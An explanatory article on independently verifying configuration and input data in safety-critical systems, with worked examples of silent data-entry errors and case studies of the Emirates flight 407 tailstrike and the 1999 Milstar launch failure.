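# Independent input verification for safety-critical configuration data

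## Configuration data and how an input can be checked

Independent input verification means checking a value that someone has entered into a safety-critical system, using a method that does not rely on that person's answer. Safety-critical systems, such as hospital infusion pumps and the computers that calculate airliners' take-off speeds, can injure or kill people or destroy expensive equipment if they fail. Engineers test the programs in these systems extensively, but the values used on a given day come from sources such as a pilot reading a load sheet or a technician copying a constant from a table. If a value is wrong, even a program without faults will produce an incorrect result.

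### What counts as configuration data

Configuration data are the values, separate from the program code, that set how a finished system behaves in a particular use. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), the current edition of a handbook from a British network of safety engineers, academics and regulators, gives a definition from a 2008 European regulation that is no longer in force: data that "configures a generic software system to a particular instance of its use". A similar definition in the same glossary includes an example from air traffic control, in which two control centres may run the same flight-data software but each loads the positions of the airways, reporting points, navigation aids and airports in its own airspace.

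In the previous edition, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) sorted safety-related data into 25 categories, four of which it classed as configuration. Infrastructure data set up the system, behavioural data change what it does, and adaptation data fit it to a particular site. The fourth category is the data that train a machine-learning system, which shape the program and raise problems of their own. A take-off weight or a drug dose, which someone enters afresh for each use, would probably go under a separate category called dynamic data. The wider sense of configuration data covers these values too, because they can go wrong in the same way as a network address for one site. In each case a person supplies the value, and nothing in the code determines whether it is right.

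Standards draw the line between code and data less sharply. IEC 61508-3 is the software part of the international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Its 2010 edition defines "software" to include data as well as programs, so the rules on software design also apply to configuration data. Where such data largely determine what a safety function does, the standard requires developers to use suitable techniques to prevent faults during the data's design, production, loading and modification. An annex gives guidance on data-driven systems, which have ready-made functions that data adapt to an application. The guidance varies with how much freedom the person configuring the system has, from setting a few parameters to work close to programming.

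Treating data as a kind of software has the advantage of putting data under the same review and change control. However, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Data Safety Initiative first met in January 2013 in the belief that safety practice and standards gave data too little attention. In *Data Safety* (2015), an early edition of its handbook, the group objected that many standards handle data much like software, although the two can have very different properties.

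The 2026 edition lists two dozen such properties, and the loss of any of them can be a hazard. Integrity means that the data are correct, true and unaltered. Consistency means that they describe the world in the same way, for instance by using the same units. Timeliness means that they are current enough for their use, and traceability means that someone can follow them back to their source. These properties relate a value to the world outside the computer. Unlike a correct subroutine, which stays correct as long as its specification is unchanged, a correct passenger count becomes wrong when one passenger fails to board.

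### Why testing the code does not test the data

An engineer tests a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing each output with what the specification requires. Suppose the program computes a function *f*, the true value for today's job is *x*, and the operator enters *y* instead. A perfect program returns *f*(*y*), as specified, but the user needed *f*(*x*). The error comes entirely from the difference between *x* and *y*, which no test of *f* can reduce because neither value existed when the engineer ran the tests.

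Data also change faster than anyone can repeat the tests. The Safety-Critical Systems Club points out that hardware and software may rarely change once engineers have assured them, but data change often, and the ease of changing them is one reason for building data-driven systems. Engineers therefore cannot always go back to the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, each time a value changes. A value that was valid last month may be invalid in the same system today.

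Testing every possible configuration in advance does not remove the need to check the configuration data. A system with 20 on-off settings has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, configurations, which would take about 12 days to test at one per second. With 30 settings, testing would take about 34 years. Even complete results would show only that the program behaves as specified under each configuration, not which configuration suits a particular hospital or stretch of railway.

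The glossary in the 2026 edition defines data verification as comparing the output of a process with its inputs and with the rules that apply to it, and data validation as checking whether the data meet the needs of their intended use. If a clerk accurately copies last week's figure, the data pass verification against the source document but fail validation because the document is out of date.

Operators used to be the final check on data, since a trained person might notice an odd figure on the screen. By 2015 the Safety-Critical Systems Club considered it unreasonable to rely on this for many systems, given the volume and complexity of their data.

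### How a value goes wrong

A data-entry error is a value that someone types, copies, selects or scales wrongly when entering it into a system. The common forms follow. The examples of stale charts and the default passenger type come from the club's collection of accidents and incidents, and the other examples are invented.

- Mistyped digit: a dispatcher types a runway length of 2,140 metres as 2,740.
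- Shifted decimal point: an engineer enters a valve's closing time of 0.35 seconds as 3.5.
- Wrong unit: a loader enters 5,000 pounds of fuel in a field that takes kilograms.
- Wrong source field: a clerk copies a patient's heart rate, 74, into the box for weight.
- Stale value: the crew of the *Navigator Scorpio*, which ran aground in 2014, were sailing with out-of-date charts.
- Scaling applied twice: an altimeter already reports in metres, but a technician loads the feet-to-metres factor as well, and 3,048 metres becomes 929.
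- Default left in place: a check-in system recorded children on a Qantas Boeing 737 as adults, because "adult" was the default.

These errors differ in how far they move a value, which affects how easily people notice them. A shifted decimal point changes a number by a factor of ten or more. Confusing pounds with kilograms changes it by a factor of about 2.2, which often leaves it inside the normal range. A mistyped digit can do great harm if it is at the front of a number but none if it is at the end. A stale value may once have been correct, so it still looks right.

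Designers often choose a neutral default such as 0, or an unrealistic one such as "VOID", but the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that even these can remain in the data and be mistaken for real values. It suggests adding a validity flag, a separate marker that records whether the value in a field is real. "Adult" is harder to spot as a default than 0 because it is an ordinary entry. On the Qantas flight, from Perth to Canberra in May 2014, the aircraft felt nose-heavy and the pilot had to pull back hard to lift off. The aircraft exceeded the calculated take-off safety speed by about 25 knots, and the rest of the flight was normal.

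### A wrong value that raises no alarm

In this invented example, a program calculates a single dose of a medicine from a child's weight. The child is a baby who weighs 8.4 kilograms, but the ward scale reads in pounds, and the nurse enters the number it shows.

```
Weight entered:  18.5            (permitted: 2 to 150 kg)
Dose rate:       15 mg per kg
Dose:            18.5 × 15 = 277.5 mg
Limit check:     277.5 mg is below 1,000 mg: accept
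```

The correct dose is 8.4 × 15 = 126 milligrams, and the baby would receive 2.2 times that amount. The program has worked as designed, since the weight is within the permitted range, the multiplication is right, and the result is well under the limit. A dose of 277.5 milligrams would even look familiar on a children's ward, because it is correct for a child of about five. Narrowing the range would not help much, since a program for children has to accept both 8.4 and 18.5 kilograms.

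This is a silent error, a wrong input that raises no alarm because the system accepts it and computes a plausible result. Such errors can go unnoticed for months. In one of the club's cases, a software misconfiguration in a scanner at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles persisted for 18 months and exposed 206 patients to about eight times the intended dose of radiation.

### The kinds of check

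A reasonableness check tests whether a value lies in a plausible range or agrees with other known values. The dosing program's range limits missed the error, but comparing the weight with the baby's age would have caught it. Narrower limits catch more errors but also produce more false alarms, in which the check rejects a correct value.

In double entry, one person types the same data twice, or two people type them once each, and a machine compares the versions and flags any difference. This is meant to catch typing errors. If the source document is wrong, both versions will contain the same error and the comparison will not detect it.

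A check digit is an extra digit that a fixed rule derives from the other digits of a number. For the number 4073, one such rule multiplies the digits by 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adds the results, which gives 20 + 0 + 21 + 6 = 47. The check digit is whatever brings the total to a multiple of 11, in this case 8, so the full number is 40738. If someone swaps two digits and types 47038, the total is 62, which is not a multiple of 11, and the machine rejects the entry. This rule detects any single wrong digit and any swap of neighbouring digits. The method suits numbers that an organisation issues in advance, such as patient or part numbers, but a newly measured weight has no check digit unless the scale supplies one. Longer codes of this kind, called checksums, can detect changes to whole files, but not a value that was already wrong when the checksum was calculated.

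A human check can be independent or primed, and a signed form may not show which it was. In an independent check, the checker obtains the value or result from the source without seeing or hearing the first person's answer, whereas in a primed check the checker has already seen or heard it. A nurse requests an independent check by handing a colleague the chart and asking for the dose, and a primed check by asking "277.5, is that right?" The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends an independent check only at its higher levels of risk, and describes it as a separate person or system checking the data independently. That wording leaves open whether the checker may see the first answer.

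A checker who works without seeing the first answer can still repeat the first mistake. Suppose the nurse has written "18.5" on the chart with no unit. A colleague who works alone from that chart will also arrive at 277.5 milligrams. This is a shared error, a mistake that affects both the original work and its check because both rely on the same source, assumption or tool. One way to catch it is what the club calls a ground-truth check, which compares the data with physical measurements. Here, that would mean weighing the baby again on a scale that shows its unit.

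A second calculation repeats the first with a different method, program or person and checks whether the two results agree within a stated tolerance. If a hospital allows a difference of 5 per cent, results of 126 and 129 milligrams agree, but 126 and 277.5 milligrams do not. The comparison always tests the arithmetic, but it tests the inputs only if the second person or program collects them afresh.

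The last kind of check is a test of the configured system itself. Engineers load the values into the finished system and watch what it does before anyone depends on it. For example, a fire-alarm installer can load a building's floor plan into the alarm panel and set off each detector in turn to see whether the panel shows the right room. The club's related methods include a checklist of correct behaviour before use and parallel running, in which staff compare two systems working side by side. Such a test can expose a wrong value from any source, provided that it exercises that value and somebody knows the correct behaviour. It suits settings that stay in place for months better than a dose or a take-off weight, because the first full run with those values is usually in real use.

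## Emirates flight 407 and the take-off weight

On the night of 20 March 2009, Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340-500 bound for Dubai with 275 people on board, struck its tail on the runway and ran off the end while taking off from Melbourne Airport. The first officer had typed the aircraft's weight into a laptop as 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9, and the crew went through a series of checks without noticing the error. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft landed back at Melbourne about an hour later with serious damage under its rear fuselage.

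The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the government's accident investigation agency, reconstructed the preparations from the cockpit voice recorder and crew interviews. The ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) concluded that the first officer most likely hit the 2 key instead of the 3 beside it. The aircraft's flight computer showed the correct weight of 361.9 tonnes, the sum of 135.3 tonnes of fuel and a "zero fuel weight" (the loaded aircraft without its fuel) of 226.6 tonnes. The first officer meant to add one tonne to this for last-minute changes, a common practice that saved crews from repeating the calculation if a late passenger turned up.

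### How weight sets the speeds and the thrust

An aircraft leaves the ground when the lift from its wings equals its weight. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so the speed needed is

```
V = √(2mg / ρSC)
```

where *m* is the aircraft's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of the air, *S* the wing area and *C* a coefficient that depends on the flaps and the angle of the wing. If only the mass changes, the speed changes with its square root. An aircraft of 262.9 tonnes needs about 85 per cent of the speed of one of 362.9 tonnes.

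Weight also determines how much thrust the engines must produce, because the same thrust accelerates a heavier aircraft more slowly. Airlines often take off with less than full thrust to reduce engine wear. On an Airbus, the crew does this by entering a "FLEX" temperature higher than the real air temperature. The engine controls then limit thrust as if the air were that hot, so a higher FLEX temperature gives less thrust.

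The laptop calculated this temperature, a flap setting and three speeds. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilots can begin to abandon the take-off. VR, the rotation speed, is the speed at which the pilot raises the nose. V2 is the minimum safe climbing speed if an engine fails. After the accident, investigators entered both weights into one of the aircraft's laptops.

| Result | For 262.9 tonnes (used) | For 362.9 tonnes (intended) |
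|---|---|---|
| V1 | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| VR | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| V2 | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| FLEX temperature | 74°C | 43°C |
| Flap setting | 1+F (17 degrees) | 3 (29 degrees) |
| Green dot speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

Green dot speed is the most efficient flying speed with the flaps and wheels retracted. It plays no part in the take-off run, but the airline used it to check the weight because the speed depends only on weight and altitude.

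### On the runway

The aircraft began its run at 22:30:51 with 3,536 metres of runway ahead. It took 2,418 metres to reach V1. With the right settings, it would have reached the correct, higher V1 after 1,710 metres and left the ground after 2,540. The captain called "rotate" with 1,043 metres left, but the nose was slow to respond when the first officer pulled back on his sidestick. The captain called again and the nose came up, but at that speed the wings could not lift the aircraft, and its tail hit the runway 265 metres from the end.

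The captain realised that something was wrong and selected full thrust with 57 metres of runway left. The aircraft passed the end of the runway at 157 knots with its wheels still on the ground, and became airborne a moment later. It then hit a light and several antennas, which disabled the airport's instrument landing system. The ATSB judged that the overrun was inevitable by the time the captain acted, but that full thrust very likely limited the consequences.

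None of the four pilots in the cockpit, two operating the aircraft and two relief, noticed the slow acceleration until near the end of the runway. No instrument displayed it, and no procedure required the crew to monitor it. All four thought the take-off felt typical of a heavy A340.

Flight recorder data show that acceleration peaked at 0.125 g on the accident flight. On earlier flights, the same aircraft had reached 0.204 g at 324.2 tonnes but only 0.176 g at 266.5 tonnes. Crews adjust thrust to the runway and the conditions, so a light aircraft can accelerate more slowly than a heavy one. This helps explain why the feel of the acceleration was a poor guide to the aircraft's weight.

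### The checks before departure

The airline's procedures included five checks that could have exposed the wrong weight in the laptop. The flight computer held the right weight throughout, so a check could catch the error only by comparing a laptop figure with one from the flight computer or the loadsheet, the document that lists the aircraft's weights.

Before any of these checks began, the first officer thought that the FLEX temperature of 74°C looked high. He meant to look into it, but other tasks distracted him and he expected later checks to find any mistake. He had little reason to question the other results. Over the previous two months, the four pilots had flown several types of Airbus at take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, with take-off speeds that varied by more than 50 knots. All four had used figures in the A340-500 that were very close to the wrong ones. The captain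 and first officer told investigators that such figures had become "just numbers". The pilots' flying had given them almost no sense of what was normal, which they needed to judge whether a figure was reasonable.

The captain then took the laptop to check the first officer's entries. This check was supposed to include comparing the weight typed into the laptop with the weight in the flight computer. The two weights had been entered separately and differed by 99 tonnes. The captain read the runway details aloud and continued in silence, so the recording does not show whether he reached the weight. He remembered being distracted. During the 29-second check, both pilots answered an unrelated remark, and the first officer was preparing to read a departure clearance back to air traffic control.

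Next, the two pilots should have compared the same two weights aloud, but they skipped this check. The captain went straight to entering the speeds and FLEX temperature into the flight computer while the first officer made his radio call. The ATSB thought the captain might have resumed the procedure at the wrong step after an interruption, or moved on without realising he had not finished.

The pilots did complete the data-entry confirmation, in which the captain read out the values he had entered and the first officer compared them with those on his flight plan. The values matched because the first officer had copied his from the same laptop calculation. This step was not one of the five checks and was not meant to test the weight. It could catch a mistake in copying the results, but both sets of figures were based on the same wrong weight.

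The third of the five checks was to be done silently. Each pilot was to compare the weight in the flight computer with the weight written on the first officer's flight plan, and to repeat the calculation if the flight computer's was greater. The figures were again independent, and the flight computer's 361.9 tonnes was clearly greater than the flight plan's 262.9 tonnes. Investigators could not establish whether either pilot made the comparison. The instruction read "CHECK/REVISE IF REQ'D", which a pilot could take to mean that the check was needed only if the weight had changed. The weight had not changed, so the step may also have looked like a repeat of an earlier one.

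The loadsheet confirmation came next, and this time the first officer did see the discrepancy. He read 361.9 tonnes correctly from the flight computer and turned to his flight plan, where he had written 262.9. He said "326.9", then immediately corrected himself to 362.9, the number he expected. He believed he had miscopied the weight from the laptop, so he changed the first handwritten 2 to a 3. The captain heard two weights one tonne apart, which satisfied the check. This was effectively a primed check for the captain, because he heard a colleague's corrected version of the laptop weight and did not look at the laptop again.

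The last check compared green dot speeds. The flight computer calculated its speed from the zero fuel weight and the fuel, while the laptop used the typed take-off weight, so the two calculations had separate inputs. The square-root rule applies almost exactly at green dot speed, because the flaps are retracted and the wing is at its most efficient angle. The rule gives 265 × √(262.9/362.9), or about 226 knots, close to the laptop's 225. The procedure allowed a difference of 2 knots, but the two speeds differed by 40.

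The captain had read out the laptop's 225 knots, and the first officer had replied "checked", although he did not recall comparing it with anything. When the first officer then read 265 from the flight computer, the captain hesitated and said "yes" instead of the standard "checked". The captain should have had the 225 written on his copy of the flight plan, which had no space for it, and he usually wrote it on a separate piece of paper. The ATSB suggested that he was relying on memory. Since both numbers began with 2 and ended with 5, and he was expecting a difference of a knot or two, he may have looked only at the last digit.

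The procedure for this check also had a flaw that played no part in the accident. Captains could take the green dot speed from a printed handbook instead of the laptop. A captain who looked it up under the correct weight would have got 265, the same speed the flight computer gave, and the check would have passed without testing the weight entered in the laptop.

The relief captain usually reviewed the laptop's figures or repeated the calculation on the spare laptop. This extra check was not required. It might have helped that night, but the first officer was using the main laptop and the people in the cockpit blocked the way to the spare.

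The crew trusted these checks partly because both operating pilots had known them to catch laptop errors before. The first officer said he usually looked at the right-hand digits of the weight, where small changes in fuel or the extra tonne show up, because most of the weight errors he had met were there. But in a 2004 study cited by the ATSB, Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson observed airline crews and found that the crews detected fewer than half of their errors, and that defences such as checklists caught only 0.8 per cent.

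### Other flights with wrong take-off data

The accident led the ATSB to look for similar cases. Its *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011) covers 20 international and 11 Australian accidents and incidents between January 1989 and June 2009, including the one at Melbourne. Two of the other cases began with almost the same error. At New York in 1991, a flight engineer used 242,000 pounds instead of 342,000 for a Douglas DC-8. The captain abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the runway and was destroyed by fire. At Auckland in 2003, the first officer of a Boeing 747 wrote 247,400 kilograms instead of 347,400, and the aircraft's tail struck the runway.

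Crews entered a value incorrectly in only three of the 11 Australian cases. In three others they failed to update a value, in two they used the wrong manual, in two they used the wrong figure, and in one they did not recheck the data after conditions changed. Where the ATSB could identify the faulty value, it was a take-off speed in five cases, a weight in three and a FLEX temperature in two.

The ATSB also classified the factors that contributed to the international cases. Crew actions, such as poor monitoring and checking, made up 39 per cent of these factors. Missing or inadequate safeguards made up 31 per cent, and local conditions such as time pressure, distraction and inexperience made up 27 per cent. One accident could have several factors, so these percentages are shares of factors rather than accidents.

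The study cannot show how often such errors happen or what proportion the checks catch. Crews rarely have to report a mistake that they correct before take-off, so successful checks are largely missing from the data. For ten of the Australian cases, the ATSB had only the pilots' accounts. The cases do show how varied the errors are, and a remedy for one type can fail to prevent the others.

### Separate calculations on two laptops

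By October 2009, Emirates had changed its procedures so that two crew members calculated the take-off figures separately, each on their own laptop. The accident aircraft already carried two laptops, but the second was a spare. If the captain had entered 362.9 tonnes into it, he would have got a rotation speed of 161 knots, while the first officer had 145. Separate calculations can also expose a wrong runway or temperature, as long as neither pilot tells the other which values to enter.

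They would not reveal a wrong weight that both pilots copied from the same loadsheet or flight computer, and two pilots can also share a misunderstanding. At Shanghai in 2005, the second officer of an A340 entered the zero fuel weight instead of the take-off weight. Every member of the crew had previously flown the Boeing 767, whose take-off weight is similar to an A340's zero fuel weight, so the number did not look strange.

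About five minutes after lift-off, the first officer of flight 407 took out the laptop to plan the landing, and the crew saw the wrong weight still on its take-off page. They then made three independent calculations for the landing, using both the laptop and the printed handbook, and landed without further trouble at about 280 tonnes. The procedure succeeded, but this is little evidence of how well separate calculations catch errors, because the ATSB does not mention any mistake for them to find.

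### Comparison with the flight computer and limits on entries

Another remedy uses the weight already in the flight computer. In July 2009, Airbus announced that it was developing a function called Take-off Securing, which compares the speeds that pilots enter with limits that the flight computer calculates from its own weight. Airbus simulated the accident flight's entries in 2010, and the function displayed a warning. The function could help in a case like Auckland, where the flight computer had the right weight and had calculated its own speeds. The captain replaced those speeds with ones about 20 knots different, and the computer gave no warning.

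The comparison fails if the weight in the flight computer is wrong. In September 2008, a Boeing 747 crew at Sydney had to enter a false zero fuel weight temporarily to correct another setting, and a wrong weight stayed in the computer. The second officer noticed that the computer showed a V2 of 158 knots while a control panel showed 168. The captain was wearing new bifocal glasses, so the crew assumed he had misread the panel when setting it and changed it to 158. The airline later calculated that the aircraft had rotated at a speed about 13 knots too low. As at Melbourne, the crew had resolved a discrepancy by changing the correct figure.

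A check on speeds may also miss an error in thrust, because the speeds can be correct even when the thrust setting is wrong. At Cairns in 2007, an Airbus A320 crew entered the maximum FLEX temperature instead of the one they had calculated, because the two were next to each other on their data card.

Simple limits on the weight would have done little for flight 407. A limit can reject 36.29 or 3,629 tonnes, but the same A340 had taken off at 246.3 tonnes on a recent flight, so its software had to accept 262.9. A better test would check the weights against each other. The ATSB pointed out that the laptop could do this if pilots entered the zero fuel weight, the fuel and the take-off weight separately. On flight 407 the first two came to 361.9 tonnes, so the laptop could have rejected 262.9. This works rather like a check digit, except that the extra information comes from the loading of the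 aircraft. It would also catch a zero fuel weight entered as a take-off weight, but not a loadsheet with wrong figures that still add up.

In October 2011, Airbus said it also planned a check on whether the runway was long enough. This might help in a case like New Orleans in 1989, where a Boeing 727 crew did their calculations for a 9,228-foot runway and took off from a 7,000-foot one. The check would need data on which runway the aircraft was actually using.

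### Monitoring acceleration during take-off

All these checks examine the data, whereas a take-off monitor would compare the aircraft's actual acceleration with the expected acceleration and warn the pilots if the aircraft was accelerating too slowly. The actual acceleration depends on the aircraft's real mass, regardless of the weight entered. With the same thrust, and ignoring drag and friction, a 361.9-tonne aircraft accelerates about 27 per cent more slowly than a 262.9-tonne one. A monitor could therefore have detected a problem on flight 407 even if it had used the wrong weight to calculate the expected acceleration.

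The warning would have to come early enough for the crew to stop or add thrust. A monitor would miss a wrong rotation speed entered with the correct thrust, because the rotation speed does not affect the acceleration. It could also miss a wrong FLEX temperature if it calculated the expected acceleration from the selected thrust, since the engines would be delivering that thrust.

Investigation agencies had recommended work on such systems since 1971, but regulators still did not require them when the ATSB published its findings in December 2011. The European Aviation Safety Agency considered their feasibility unproven and was helping to set up an expert group that might develop a standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that in the past it had found their complexity more of a problem than reliance on "adequate airmanship", though it was willing to look at new information.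 The ATSB called the FAA's apparent inaction a missed opportunity and recommended that it give crews a way to detect poor acceleration. Airbus was studying the feasibility of its own monitor, with a target of 2015 for the A380 and between 2015 and 2020 for the A320, A330 and A340 families.

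## The Milstar launch and the filter constant

Engineers have months to check a rocket's software settings, far longer than the minutes an airline crew has between entering a take-off weight and using it. On 30 April 1999, a Titan IV B rocket with a Centaur upper stage lifted off from Cape Canaveral carrying a Milstar military communications satellite. One constant in the Centaur's navigation software was -0.1992476 instead of -1.992476. As a result, the Centaur could not control its roll and left the satellite in a useless orbit. The satellite had cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million.

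In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, MIT engineering professor Nancy Leveson drew on the Air Force accident investigation board's report to trace the constant from a memo to the launch pad. The wrong value got past a sign-off review, the developers' tests and an outside verification contractor. Engineers at the launch site noticed its effects a week before the flight.

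### What the filter did

The Centaur was supposed to carry the satellite to an orbit 22,300 miles high. Its navigation unit ran two programs. Honeywell's measurement software calculated the vehicle's position, velocity and rotation rate. Flight control software from Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, used these figures to command the main engines and the small thrusters that turned and steadied the vehicle.

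Fuel sloshing inside the satellite could disturb the Centaur's roll, its rotation about its long axis. If the flight control software responded to the sloshing, it could make the rolling worse. Lockheed Martin therefore designed a digital filter to remove movement at 4 radians per second, or about one slosh every 1.6 seconds.

A simplified example shows how an error in one of the filter's five constants could wipe out the signal. Many digital filters calculate each output from recent measurements and their own last two outputs. In this example, the vehicle is rolling at a steady 1 degree per second. The constant 1.992476 comes from the Centaur (its minus sign cancels against a subtraction in the formula), and the other numbers are invented.

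```
Output = measurements + constant × last output − 0.9935 × output before that

1.992476:    0.001024 + 1.992476 × 1 − 0.9935 × 1 = 1
0.1992476:   0.001024 + 0.1992476 × 0.00057 − 0.9935 × 0.00057 = 0.00057
```

The small contributions from the measurements build up over many steps to the true rate when the constant is correct. If the constant is a tenth of its correct value, they can't build up, and the output settles at less than a thousandth of the true rate. The flight control software on the real Centaur also received a roll rate of zero or nearly zero.

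### How the Centaur used up its control propellant

The flight plan called for three main-engine burns to put the Centaur into a low parking orbit, then a long elliptical orbit, and finally a circular orbit at its final altitude. Between burns it would coast, using its thrusters to point the right way.

During the first burn, the flight control software gave commands suited to a vehicle that was not rolling. The Centaur became unstable and began to roll back and forth, which made the liquid fuel slosh in its tanks. By the end of the burn, the motion had spread to pitch and yaw, the up-and-down and side-to-side movements of the nose. The software also shut the engines down at the wrong time, and the Centaur entered the wrong parking orbit while tumbling.

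The thrusters eventually steadied the pitch and yaw, though not the roll, using almost 85 per cent of their hydrazine propellant. About 66 minutes after lift-off, the second burn began with the Centaur pointing the right way, but the rolling soon returned. About two minutes into the burn, the excessive roll commands overwhelmed pitch and yaw control as well. The vehicle tumbled for the rest of the burn and did not gain the speed it needed. About 12 minutes after the burn ended, the thrusters used the last of the hydrazine trying to stop the tumbling, so nothing could steady the Centaur during the third burn.

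The satellite ended up in an orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high. The tumbling had also damaged it, and controllers shut it down on 10 May.

Both programs had worked as specified with the data they received. Leveson notes that the board did not explore whether the flight control software could have included a reasonableness check on the roll rate. She adds that even with such a check, the Centaur might have had no safe way to recover.

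### From the memo to the flight tape

Lockheed Martin's control dynamics group designed the filter and listed the correct constants in a memo of 23 December 1997, which also gave the location of an electronic copy. In February 1999, a flight software engineer was assembling the flight tape, the file of constants for this launch. He had to combine more than 700 values, some in electronic files and some on paper, without a documented procedure.

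The electronic copy was no longer at the location given in the memo. The engineer started from another file because only its five roll filter constants needed changing, and he typed these in by hand. In scientific notation, -1.992476 can be written as -0.1992476 × 10¹. The engineer entered the exponent as 0 instead of 1, or left it out, which made the constant a tenth of what it should have been, although every digit was right.

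His supervisor did not check the entries. The control dynamics engineer responsible for the filter's design then compared a printout of the tape with the memo. Although this was a primed check, it could have exposed the error because the memo was correct. But the two documents used different number formats, so he could not match them character by character, and he missed the wrong exponent. He also did not know that someone had typed the values by hand. His own supervisor did not review the sign-off report.

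Quality assurance staff confirmed that the report had the required signatures and verified the software's checksums, but they did not check the constants. They had rated the preparation of constants as low risk because it had caused no problems on earlier launches.

### Tests that used other constants

Several groups tested the software or its design before launch, including two offices of Analex, the independent verification contractor.

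| Group | What it tested | Roll filter constants it used |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | Measurement software | Not those on the flight tape |
| Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory | Both programs together | A simulation file built from the correct design values |
| Analex, Denver | Whether the flight software matched the autopilot design | Default values |
| Analex, Cleveland | The autopilot design itself | The correct design values |

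The wrong value was on the flight tape, and none of these groups ran the software with the constants from that tape. Their tests could show that the design was sound and that the programs worked with other constants. More runs or a more realistic simulation would not have helped, because the tests did not use the wrong value.

Analex's Denver engineers used default values because their simulation treated the vehicle as a rigid body, which they believed would not exercise the filter enough to test it. Lockheed Martin's laboratory could run the real flight constants, but its engineers did not know this. That knowledge had been lost during a series of company mergers. After the accident, both groups found that a simulation with the flight constants would have revealed the error.

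The Denver office did compare the flight constants bit by bit with reference tables, but the tables contained the same wrong value because they came from the constants that Lockheed Martin had already signed off. The comparison showed only that converting the number's format had not corrupted it. Although Analex was a separate company, it shared Lockheed Martin's error.

Denver's range check did not stop the wrong value either. A range check would need very tight limits to protect a filter like the simplified one above. If that filter's constant were 1.991476, wrong by one in the third decimal place, its output would be only about half the true roll rate.

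### Low roll readings at the launch site

A rocket standing on the launch pad still rotates with the Earth, at 15 degrees per hour. At Cape Canaveral, about 28.5 degrees north, an upright rocket's sensors should measure 15 × sin 28.5°, or roughly 7 degrees per hour, around its roll axis. Engineers could compare the filtered roll rate with this known physical value, and the software was consistently reporting zero.

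About a week before launch, Lockheed Martin staff at the site noticed that the filtered roll rates were much lower than expected. Neither they nor the guidance specialists on site could explain why. On Friday 23 April, a guidance engineer left a voicemail for the head of control dynamics in Denver, saying that the roll rate had changed significantly after the latest filter constants went in. She also emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday until Monday.

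The head of control dynamics listened to the message with the engineer who had specified the constants, and they telephoned the supervisor, who could not find the email at first and promised to call back. By the time the supervisor had read it and spoken to the head of control dynamics again, the engineer who knew the constants best had left the office. The two managers agreed that new filter values on the flight tape would naturally change the readings. Nobody in Denver asked to see the data or spoke to the engineer who had raised the problem. The explanation was plausible, since the values had changed, but it did not establish whether the new readings were right.

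On launch day, another engineer saw the low roll rates and ran a programmed check on the gyroscopes, the sensors that measure rotation. The check indicated that they were sensing the Earth's rotation correctly, but it filtered their measurements with default constants, so it did not test the filter that would be used in flight. An engineer who saw the data as the service tower rolled back also could not identify the problem, because he had no procedure for reviewing the roll rate and no reference value to compare it with.

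### Testing with the values that will fly

A simulation with the actual flight tape would have tested the typed constant together with the software that used it. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson's study of five losses, states the general principle as "fly what you test and test what you fly". Her other cases include the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had simulated the software with flight-path data from the older Ariane 4, although they knew the new rocket would fly differently.

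Leveson warns that after any accident it is easy to think of a test that would have caught the error, but hard to prove that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. That objection is weaker for the Milstar launch, because running the flight tape would not have required anyone to suspect a typing error, let alone guess which of more than 700 constants was wrong.

A tenfold error that makes a simulated rocket tumble is obvious, but engineers could miss a smaller one that looks like normal variation. The expected result can also be wrong. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 after its ground software produced thruster data in English instead of metric units. The software's developers reported that the hand-calculated results for the acceptance test contained the same error as the software's output, so the two agreed.

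Engineers cannot reproduce every condition of a space flight on the ground. White (2008), in *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, divided a mission into stages and marked which conditions a test can reproduce. According to her table, tests cannot reproduce the configuration during ascent or the environment in which a satellite finds the Sun. A file of constants is much easier to reproduce than weightlessness, but the simulation must still be realistic enough to exercise the constants.

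A test also covers only the version of the file that engineers ran, so they need to repeat the test if someone later changes one constant. A checksum can confirm that the file in the rocket is identical to the one tested. The Aerospace Corporation's *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide* (2024) sets out a formal version of this testing method for space, launch and ground systems.

### Organisational causes and the typing error

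Early accounts focused on the filter constant. In June 1999, Energy Daily's *NRO Blames Human Error For Launch Mishaps* reported that Keith Hall, who ran the US spy satellite agency, had told Congress that "a misplaced decimal point" caused the failure, though he also blamed poor quality control. The Air Force board went further and attributed the loss to a failed process for developing, testing and assuring the software.

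Leveson agrees with the board and extends the argument beyond the software process. In her accident model, STAMP, safety depends on controls at every level, from the software to company managers and government agencies. Investigators therefore have to ask why each level failed to keep the system within safe limits. People often mistype numbers, so an organisation should expect it. She argues that if the organisation corrects one number but leaves its controls unchanged, another error can cause the next loss.

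A good deal of evidence points to weak controls. The board could not find anyone responsible for the whole software process. The Air Force programme office had no full-time staff for the Titan/Centaur software because it considered the software "mature, stable". Since 1994 it had cut its outside support for monitoring software development and testing by more than half. It was also moving from direct oversight of contractors to a looser role called "insight", without a detailed plan for who would do what.

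These facts help explain why so many checks missed the same value and why the warning from the launch site was not acted on. They do not show how much each weakness raised the risk, because Leveson studied projects that had ended in losses and did not compare them with successful projects, which might have had similar staff cuts and confused responsibilities. She also acknowledges that parts of her explanation, such as complacency at the launch site, are speculation.

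There are also practical reasons to address the typing error directly. If Lockheed Martin had kept the original electronic file, the engineer would not have had to type the constants. A program could have converted the memo's values and the tape's values to the same format and flagged any difference. The company's simulation laboratory had a file built from the correct values. Comparing the values would have caught this error without reforming the Air Force's oversight, although it would not have caught a mistake in the original design.

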